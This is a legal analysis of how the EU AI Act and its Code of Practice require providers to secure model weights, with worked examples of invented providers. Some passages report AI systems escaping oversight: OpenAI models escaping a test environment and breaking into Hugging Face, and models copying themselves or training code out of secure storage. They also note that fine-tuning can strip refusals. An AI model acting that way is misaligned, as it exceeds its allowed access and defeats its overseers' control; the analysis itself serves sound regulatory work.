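# Protecting AI model weights under the EU Code of Practice: what is required and whether it is enough

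## What are model weights, and why does EU law require their protection?

The weights of an AI model, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the fixed quantities in that arithmetic. They start out close to random, producing gibberish, and training adjusts them gradually over trillions of words until the output is useful. The finished model's abilities, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in software, depend on them. The program that carries out the arithmetic is short by comparison, and developers have published many versions of it.

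EU law requires the companies that provide the most capable AI models to protect those models against theft and leakage. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, states this duty in a single clause. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, a voluntary document that accompanies the Act, explains in more detail how to meet it.

### What a thief gets

Developers keep weights in ordinary computer files. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the files can run the model without paying to train it, if they have enough suitable hardware, which cloud companies rent out by the hour.

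Most people who use a leading model have no access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, so the developer can log requests, close an account, or take the model offline when something goes wrong. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy, which the thief can duplicate and pass on. The copy also does not wear out, though it falls behind as better models appear.

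Someone who steals a model's weights can also avoid or remove many of its safeguards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives examples of safety measures that a developer might use. Some of them, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users, run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. Training the model to refuse certain requests does change the weights, but a thief can change them again. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, on examples in which the model complies will usually remove the refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Removing dangerous material from the training data probably holds up better, since the model never learned it, though a determined thief could try to teach it what is missing. The Code lists both "vulnerability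 to adversarial removal of guardrails" and vulnerability to theft and leakage as sources of systemic risk.

Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but these may not lead them to spend enough on security. A developer whose weights are stolen mainly loses its lead over competitors, and a firm that considers only its own finances will spend on security in proportion to that loss. If someone uses the stolen copy for an attack, most of the harm falls on other people. Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every provider under their chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyber-attacks; manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions; and humans losing control of a model. A provider that judges these risks acceptable usually assumes that its safeguards are working, and it can no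 longer assume this once the weights are stolen.

### Which models fall under the duty

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which Article 3 defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It sets heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. The market effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

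Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters this class in one of two ways. Either technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because evaluations take time and can be disputed, the law also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 of them a second at peak speed, so one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold.

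These two measures can diverge because what counts as "most advanced" changes as the field progresses, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when technical progress makes it necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, places four extra obligations on the provider of a systemic-risk model, meaning the company that bears the legal duties for it. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under Article 55(1)(d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or mention weights.

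The Act mentions model weights in recital 115. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 115* covers accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures as well as cyberattacks and theft. The measures it lists include "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" and controlling both digital and physical access. However, these measures only "could" help, where they suit the circumstances and the risks, and protection should last for the whole life of the model only "if appropriate". From the Act alone, a provider would know that it ought to secure its weights but would have little idea how strong that security should be.

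### What a signature is worth

The Code is meant to close that gap. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on weights, concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk.

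Providers do not have to sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on it for that purpose until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard requested by the Commission. Only a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity under Article 55(2), meaning that regulators assume a company following the standard is following the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless describes the incentive to sign the Code as a "presumption of conformity". The Code's opening page states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could follow the Code and still, in principle, be found to have inadequate security.

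Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also allows them some time. If a signatory has not finished the cybersecurity work under Commitment 6 immediately after signing, for example, the Office will consider it to be acting in good faith. The FAQ sets no end date for this leniency, but the stated reason is that the Code came out "only recently", which has become less convincing since its publication in July 2025.

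A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duty under Article 55 and must show by "other adequate means" that it complies. According to the European Commission, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how it works. The Code is therefore likely to serve as the benchmark in practice, even for companies that reject it. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the same would then apply to them.

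### Who has signed

On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore made the same promises about weights as the full signatories, but must prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

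Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

The number of signatories has changed over time. Euronews counted about 26 companies when the Commission announced the first signatures on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). A list that the Commission showed in April 2026 had 28 full signatories. By September, eight of those had left, all little-known organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and one new signatory had joined. None of the large developers left.

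The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many sets of weights the Code protects, because companies can sign the Safety and Security chapter even if they have no systemic-risk model and no plans for one. Several of the 21 are probably in that position. The AI Office's statement that "most of the relevant providers" have signed is more useful.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, the AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines.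 It calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

*Article 111* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Models put on the market on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from their first day.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover below EUR 500 million, the cap is therefore EUR 15 million. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must hear the provider before deciding. In setting the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the provider made under a code of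 practice. Grounds for a fine can include inadequate security, misleading answers to a request for information, and refusal to give the Commission access to a model.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, and its main effects are later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices and various simplifications. It did not change the rules described here. The consolidated versions of Articles 51 and 101 show no amendments, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text, has the same dates for general-purpose models as before. However, CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a provider builds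 on its own general-purpose model.

### Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 in outline

In Commitment 6, the signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. The commitment omits the recital's qualifier "if appropriate". A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

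Signatories carry out the commitment through two measures. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory writes down a Security Goal stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop. Under Measure 6.2, it puts in place the security needed to meet that goal, including the contents of Appendix 4, which has five parts and 25 objectives.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
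| 4.1 General security | 4 | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, software updates |
| 4.2 Protection of unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every device that stores them, encryption |
| 4.3 Hardening of interfaces to the weights | 4 | Security review of software that can reach them, limits on output rate |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, isolated environments for running models |
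| 4.5 Security assurance | 7 | External security reviews, simulated attacks, intrusion detection |

Each objective has a default measure. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently. It may also phase in the measures as a model grows more capable.

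## What exactly must be protected, and for how long?

Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised release of a model, unauthorised access to it, and theft. The Code defines none of these terms, and they overlap. An employee who posts the weights online without permission has released them, and an intruder who copies them to a private server has stolen them. Unauthorised access is the widest category because it requires no copy. It would include an intruder who runs the model on the provider's own machines with the filters switched off. Accidental leaks count too, because the signatory's Security Goal must address insider threats, and the Code's definition of these includes such leaks.

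Signatories must also protect "their physical infrastructure", a phrase that the Code leaves undefined. Appendix 4 restricts access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to staff who need to be there. A provider that rents computing power, as many do, might argue that a cloud company's building is not its own infrastructure. However, Appendix 4 also requires providers to account for every stored copy of the weights on all devices and at all locations, so they must account for copies on rented servers and copies they install on a customer's servers.

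In Appendix 4's phrase "unreleased model parameters", "unreleased" must describe the weights, not the product, because the duty to protect them ends only when they are available for public download or securely deleted. A chatbot with millions of users still has unreleased weights if nobody outside the company can download them.

### Checkpoints, variants and retired models

A provider usually has more than one set of weights for a model. During training it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Later it may fine-tune the model for several purposes. The Code's Glossary treats the results as versions of one model. For risk mitigation, which includes security, "model" means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards,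 and any version in wide use.

Versions without safety training are therefore clearly within scope. Developers keep these versions, often called "helpful-only" models, to test what a model can do when it does not refuse. They are especially attractive to thieves because there are no refusals to remove. The Code also increases the number of people who handle them. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment. Signatories may apply different security measures to that version.

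Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, and stages of development do not count as separate models. A checkpoint is therefore legally the same model as the finished product. Smaller experimental runs before the main one fall outside the lifecycle.

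Early checkpoints may fall outside the security requirements for two reasons. First, the duties for systemic-risk models begin when a model meets one of the conditions in Article 51, usually by passing 10^25 FLOP. A run planned for 10^26 FLOP passes that threshold a tenth of the way through, although the provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows this will happen. Second, the capability exemption applies to each version separately, so a half-trained checkpoint that is weaker than some downloadable model needs no protection under Commitment 6. These gaps don't matter much, since a weak checkpoint is of little use to a thief. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model, and it is within scope if the finished model is.

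Providers can stop monitoring a model once they take it off the market, but the Code requires them to keep protecting it, even in an archive, until they securely delete the weights or the weights become publicly downloadable. The Code does not define secure deletion. At a minimum, the provider would have to find every copy, including backups, and the register that Appendix 4 requires should help with this. As downloadable models improve, the capability exemption will probably cover many retired models before their weights are deleted.

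### Models that never leave the company

Providers often use a model internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before its public release. The Code fairly clearly covers this period for a model on its way to market. Its first recital includes development before release in the lifecycle, and Measure 4.2 allows signatories to proceed with development, use or sale only if the risks are acceptable.

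A model that the provider never intends to release is a harder case, and Pistillo describes the Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. For AI systems, the usable products built around a model, it also applies to providers that put them into service, which can mean supplying them for the provider's "own use in the Union". Article 2 has no equivalent wording for models, so an internal model would have to count as "placed on the market" to fall under the Act.

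It might do so through the definition of that phrase. Under Article 3, a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model, even free of charge, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The Act does not define commercial activity, so Pistillo looks to other EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company that gives its own staff an AI tool may have placed it on the market. Pistillo makes this argument about AI systems, but the definition uses the same words for systems and models.

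The European Commission accepts part of this argument. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are "essential" to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Paris would probably qualify, while one that researchers use only for experiments probably would not. It is less clear whether a model that helps to build the next commercial model would qualify, and the answer depends largely on how strictly the Commission interprets "essential".

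Under recital 97, a provider also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Because "putting into service" includes own use, an in-house coding assistant could bring its model under the Act. Pistillo gives the example of a system that a developer opens to staff in its EU offices, but warns that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled. A US company that keeps a model on American servers for American staff would have a good argument that this rule does not apply.

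The case against coverage rests on three provisions:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

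A provider could argue that a model used only for AI research falls within all three. Pistillo tries to reconcile the first two with the rest of the Act. On this reading, the Act does not cover testing before internal deployment, but it may cover internal deployment itself unless the sole purpose is scientific research and development. A research model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would presumably lose the exemption.

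Article 3(63) also creates a problem for the Commission because, read literally, it would exclude every model before launch, including the checkpoints that the guidelines treat as part of the lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading.

Whether the Act covers internal models became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing an in-house cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the incident to argue that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. OpenAI disclosed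 the incident to the AI Office, but that doesn't settle the question, since a company can disclose more than the law requires. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Signing the Code also does not settle whether a company must protect models it uses only internally. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and they ask signatories to report how they use a model to develop other models. But the Act's definitions override the Code's, so a model that is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act is not a "model" under Commitment 6. California's SB 53 is clearer. Pistillo points out that it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Thieves have no reason to avoid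 unreleased models, and a company's strongest model may be one of them.

### Training code and algorithmic insights

A thief could steal the knowledge needed to make a model instead of the model itself. The Code's Glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from their secure storage. It does not explain what associated assets are, but the obvious candidates are training code, training data and unpublished techniques (which researchers call algorithmic insights). In earlier drafts, the phrase "associated assets" appeared in the security commitment itself.

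Appendix 4 has no measures designed to keep these assets secret. All ten objectives in its second and third parts concern parameters. Signatories must run background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control such access, but not on people who work only with training code. They must check training data for tampering, which guards against sabotage but not theft. The general measures help, since multi-factor authentication and intrusion detection protect a code repository as well as they protect anything else on the network. Still, a signatory could probably follow Appendix 4 while letting every researcher read all of its training code.

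Measure 9.3 requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration, to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. If a model copied its provider's training code out of secure storage, the provider might have to report it, even though Appendix 4 contains no specific measure to protect that code.

Recital 115 of the Act mentions algorithms and data sets alongside weights and servers, but it only partly extends protection to them. Article 55 requires protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the recital presents securing algorithms as one way to provide it. The theft of a training technique alone may therefore fall outside the requirement, because the model itself is not taken.

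A better argument starts from the Code. Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" mitigations "including" those in Appendix 4, and the Glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. The AI Office could therefore argue that some providers must do more than Appendix 4 lists, for example if their unpublished techniques would help a hostile group build a dangerous model. But Commitment 6 covers only risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft, and copying an idea does not fit easily under any of these. The Commission would probably struggle to defend a fine on this ground alone.

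RAND, an American research organisation, has since studied the problem separately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the computation needed to an eighth. A competitor two years behind could therefore save most of its training costs by stealing the techniques it lacks, to the extent that they are still secret.

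Insights are harder to contain than weights. A provider can keep weights on a limited number of servers, and their size makes them slow to copy, so limiting the rate of output helps protect them. An insight may fit in a sentence, and it can exist in code on a laptop, documentation, chat messages and people's memories. It can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights. The participants they consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Employees can also give away secrets by accident, for example in a conference talk.

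The RAND framework has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to a class of attacker:

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security practices that many leading developers may already follow, with little burden on daily work |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

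From ISL2 upwards, the levels rely mainly on increasingly strict compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know a whole secret and fewer devices hold it. ISL3 gives meaningful protection against insiders and organised cybercrime while keeping a recognisable company structure. The two highest levels would change how a company works, and some of their measures may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level. They treat protection for insights as an addition to protection for weights, partly because someone with access to the weights can work out some of the techniques used to build them. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

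There are reasonable grounds for leaving insights out of the Code. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and time to train a model using a stolen technique. Most criminals and terrorists lack these resources. Providers also have a strong commercial motive to protect techniques that keep them ahead of competitors. Finally, strict compartmentalisation would slow research, including safety research.

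These arguments are weaker when the thief is a state or a rival company with large data centres. Such a thief can use stolen techniques, and may also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs, without taking the weights or the code. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

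## How does a provider decide how much security is enough?

No provider can defend its weights against every attacker, so it has to choose which ones to defend against. Under the Code, a signatory makes this choice when it sets its Security Goal under Measure 6.1. It does this before choosing any technology, because its security measures have to meet that goal.

The Code sets a minimum for both the security goal a signatory specifies and the measures it takes, so choosing a modest goal doesn't permit much less security. A more ambitious goal does require more. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, is therefore only partly right to conclude that the appropriate measures depend on the signatory's goal.

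### The attackers every goal must cover

Measure 6.1 lists "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The list follows the word "including", which in the Code introduces a required minimum. A signatory's goal therefore does not comply if it covers only outside hackers or only disgruntled staff.

The Glossary describes the outside attacker in some detail. Non-state external threats are hostile operations by non-state actors who:

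- are "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity";
- have several months and at most EUR 1 million for the operation; and
- have "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure" but no existing access to the target.

This resembles a competent criminal gang. If ten people work for six months, EUR 1 million comes to about EUR 16,700 per person per month. That pays good salaries but leaves little for expensive purchases, such as an undisclosed flaw in widely used software. The gang's existing servers and malware probably don't count towards the budget, since the limit applies to spending on the specific operation.

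The yardstick measures a group's ability, so AI tools can help a group meet it. Four people who use AI agents to do the work of ten are "roughly comparable" to ten, so more groups will reach this level as the tools improve. Ten experts with the same tools may be comparable to thirty without them. They would then exceed the yardstick, and a signatory would have to plan for them only if they count as "other expected threat actors".

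The definition of insider threats sets no limit on skill or money. It covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, AI models and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and it doesn't restrict who sent the spies. A foreign government's spy on the payroll therefore seems to qualify. If so, every signatory must plan for one, even if its security goal never mentions states.

### Must a provider plan for attacks by states?

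The Code does not define "other expected threat actors". The phrase could cover a rival company or a criminal group with EUR 5 million to spend, but the most important case is a state. If a provider expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights, does it have to plan for this?

On a strict reading, Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to include any attacker it expects, just as it must include insiders, because both are in the list that "including" makes compulsory. On this reading, "expected" is also an objective standard, meaning what a well-informed company in the same position would expect. The same sentence refers to the "current and expected capabilities" of the signatory's models, where "expected" can hardly mean whatever the signatory prefers, because Measure 1.1 requires justified estimates of when its models will reach the next level of risk. The Code's recital on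 interpretation also calls for a reading that serves the mitigation of systemic risk, and a reading that let a provider ignore its most dangerous likely attacker would not.

On a lenient reading, the signatory decides. Measure 6.1 requires it to define a goal and name the actors its security is "intended" to stop, which leaves the choice to the signatory. The measure also refers to "expected" threats, which can be read as those the signatory itself expects, whereas Measure 4.2 sets an outside standard with the words "reasonably foreseeable". The only outside attackers on the compulsory list are non-state groups, which suggests that the drafters did not mean to require protection against states. A private company may also be unable to stop a determined effort by a major power, so requiring it to do so would be hard to call proportionate.

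The strict reading is more convincing for a provider that expects a state attack. If signatories had a free choice, the words "other expected threat actors" would add nothing, because a company can always defend against more attackers than it has to. The limit to non-state groups explains why states do not belong in every goal, but not why a provider that expects them could leave them out. The lenient reading is more convincing when a provider honestly does not expect a state attack but outsiders think it should. "Expected" must mean more than "possible", but the Code gives no test for how much more.

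The objection about proportionality is weaker than it looks, because a signatory can specify which kinds of state attack its security should stop. An intelligence service may send a few deceptive emails or spend years on a top-priority operation, and RAND's scale of attackers puts routine and top-priority state operations in separate classes.

If a provider expects an operation that it cannot stop, it still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It might argue, for instance, that the state behind the operation already has comparable models and would gain little from the theft. If it has no good argument, it must reduce the risk before it proceeds with the model.

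### Who decides what is expected?

The signatory first decides how much security is enough, and its Model Report to the AI Office must describe the Security Goal, the security measures, how these meet the goal, and how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. The signatory must justify the level of risk it accepts and its replacement of any default measure. The Code expressly requires only a description of the goal itself. A signatory whose goal doesn't cover state attackers might therefore never explain why, unless the explanation is part of its case for accepting the risk.

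Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office must enforce the rules using definitions that partly depend on providers' own criteria. She adds that nobody compels providers to disclose, as decisions, the judgements behind their safety claims. That claim is too broad for signatories, which promise in Measure 10.1 to keep track of "key decisions" about risk and to provide this information if the Office requests it. But the Office has to make that request, and it may find the answers hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a similar problem with biological risks, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Code sets no common format for Security Goals either, although its standard for outside attackers provides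 one common point of comparison.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the Office disagreed with a provider about which attackers to expect, it could request corrective measures, and the dispute might eventually reach the Court of Justice. The legal question would then be whether the provider's security was "adequate" under Article 55, because the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code.

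Evidence in such a dispute could include government warnings, attacks on similar companies, the provider's network logs and its public statements. A company would struggle to argue that it does not expect foreign spies to target its models if its chief executive has told legislators that they do. New evidence after a model's release can also change how much security is enough. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its Model Report when something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks, and a credible warning of a planned theft would probably qualify.

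The Commission does not appear to have published guidance that settles how to read "other expected threat actors" in Commitment 6. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Its method, which would also work for Commitment 6, considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a legal provision should have practical effect. For "other expected threat actors", purpose and *effet utile* favour the strict reading, proportionality gives some support to the lenient one, and the wording is consistent with both.

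In a statement that appears on an unofficial website by Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, the experts who led the drafting ask the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply as new developments arise. They also recommend reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. Signatories can work out a common interpretation in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the Taskforce exists to help signatories apply the Code coherently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Taskforce's third meeting discussed how to estimate when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability. Signatories need such estimates for their Security Goals, which must take expected capabilities into account.

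### From the goal to the measures

Measure 6.2 makes Appendix 4 a minimum, so a signatory has to achieve all 25 objectives in the appendix even if its security goal is modest. It may have to do more if the goal is ambitious.

A signatory that replaces a default measure must show that the alternative achieves the same objective. For example, the default measure for reducing the risk from portable devices is a policy on removable media. A provider that physically disables the USB ports on its computers could argue that this achieves the objective more reliably, but no provider could justify having no protection on the grounds that its staff are trustworthy.

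The Code is less clear about how well a substitute must work. Eight objectives call for the "reduction" of a risk without stating by how much, so even a weak measure could meet them. One recital favours alternatives that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently, so a signatory should probably compare its substitute with the default measure. Five default measures, including encryption and simulated attacks, also contain the words "as appropriate", which leaves room for judgement even when a signatory keeps the default.

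Measure 6.2 also requires security mitigations to be "appropriate", which the Glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Glossary recognises three levels of method:

- Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available at a given time.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice.
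- More innovative methods go beyond the state of the art.

Under the Code's first recital, signatories will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A provider therefore can't defend weak security simply by showing that its competitors do no better. The state of the art may also include techniques used outside AI companies, such as those of banks or defence contractors.

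The word "necessary" also protects signatories from demands for security that would not reduce systemic risk. The Code's recital on proportionality has a similar effect, but it ties the effort to the size of the risk, not to the provider's revenue. A separate recital supports simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, and several commitments contain concessions for them, such as less detailed Model Reports, but Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 contain none. A start-up with a systemic-risk model must therefore plan for the same ten-person gang as a company with a thousand security engineers. The drafters may not have expected this to affect many start-ups. In the statement on Zacherl's website, they say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

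### Raising security as models improve

Measure 6.2 lets signatories phase in the required measures "in line with the increase in model capabilities". These include the measures in Appendix 4, so a signatory can presumably delay some of them while a model is still weak. A shortage of money or engineering time is not grounds for delay under this provision.

In practice, signatories have less room to stage their security measures than the provision suggests. The capability exemption already exempts the weakest models from Commitment 6, so staging matters only for the rest. At every stage, the signatory must also keep to an acceptable level the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

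Under this test, a provider may need better security for a new, more capable model even if its attackers have not changed. Suppose a provider puts the chance that someone steals its model in a given year at 2%, and expects its next model to do ten times as much harm if stolen. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, the provider must cut the chance of theft to 0.2% to keep the risk the same. Nobody can estimate these figures so precisely, and the Code accepts qualitative ratings such as "moderate" or "critical".

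The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. For each of the four risks that every signatory must examine, it defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. In its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages risk, the signatory describes the security it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also add a safety margin, for instance because a test may have missed some of a model's abilities or security may fail.

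### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented provider whose model is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. To measure the risk of cyber-attacks, Larkfield gives the model 40 simulated company networks and counts how many it can break into without human help. The current model breaks into 9. Larkfield sets the boundary between its two tiers at 16, but as a safety margin it will treat any model that scores 12 or more as having reached Tier 2. It estimates an 80% chance that one of its models will reach 12 between April and December 2027.

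| | Tier 1: current model | Tier 2: expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Non-state groups up to the Code's yardstick | Also criminal groups with EUR 10 million and a year to spend, and routine operations by state intelligence services |
| Insiders | Any one person with access to the weights, a model that tries to copy itself, and accidental leaks | Also two employees working together |
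| Attackers outside the goal | States, because Larkfield has no sign of their interest and rivals have stronger models | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with a separate argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Security | All 25 objectives in Appendix 4 | Also approval by two people for every copy of the weights, and storage on servers with no internet connection |
| Deadline | In place now | June 2027, or before Larkfield proceeds with a model that scores 12, if that comes first |

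The AI Office can check most of this by asking for the test results, comparing them with the tiers, and seeing whether the new servers are ready on time. A security firm that Larkfield hires to simulate an attack knows how many people to use and roughly how much to spend.

The work for Tier 2 takes six months, so Larkfield starts in December 2026, but a model could reach the tier as early as April, before the work is finished. If this happens, Larkfield may have to stop developing the model until June or find another way to make the risk acceptable. It could have avoided this problem by starting earlier.

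The most questionable part of the goal is that it excludes state attackers at Tier 1. On the strict reading of Measure 6.1, the Office could object that a company in Larkfield's position should expect at least routine state attacks. But Larkfield has given its reasons for the exclusion, so the two sides can debate those reasons.

A second invented provider, Osmund, writes a shorter goal: "We protect our models from sophisticated threat actors with industry-leading security that evolves with their capabilities." Osmund doesn't say who the attackers are or what resources they have, and it omits insiders. "Industry-leading" security could still be inadequate if every other provider's is too, and Osmund gives no tiers or dates for how its security "evolves". Its testers could not tell which attackers to imitate, and almost any test result would be consistent with the goal.

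Osmund could try to fix this by copying the Code's list of non-state external threats, insider threats and other expected threat actors. The Glossary defines non-state external threats, so that item would be clear. But Measure 6.1 requires a goal that "specifies" the threat actors, and "other expected threat actors" would not do that unless Osmund said whom it expects.

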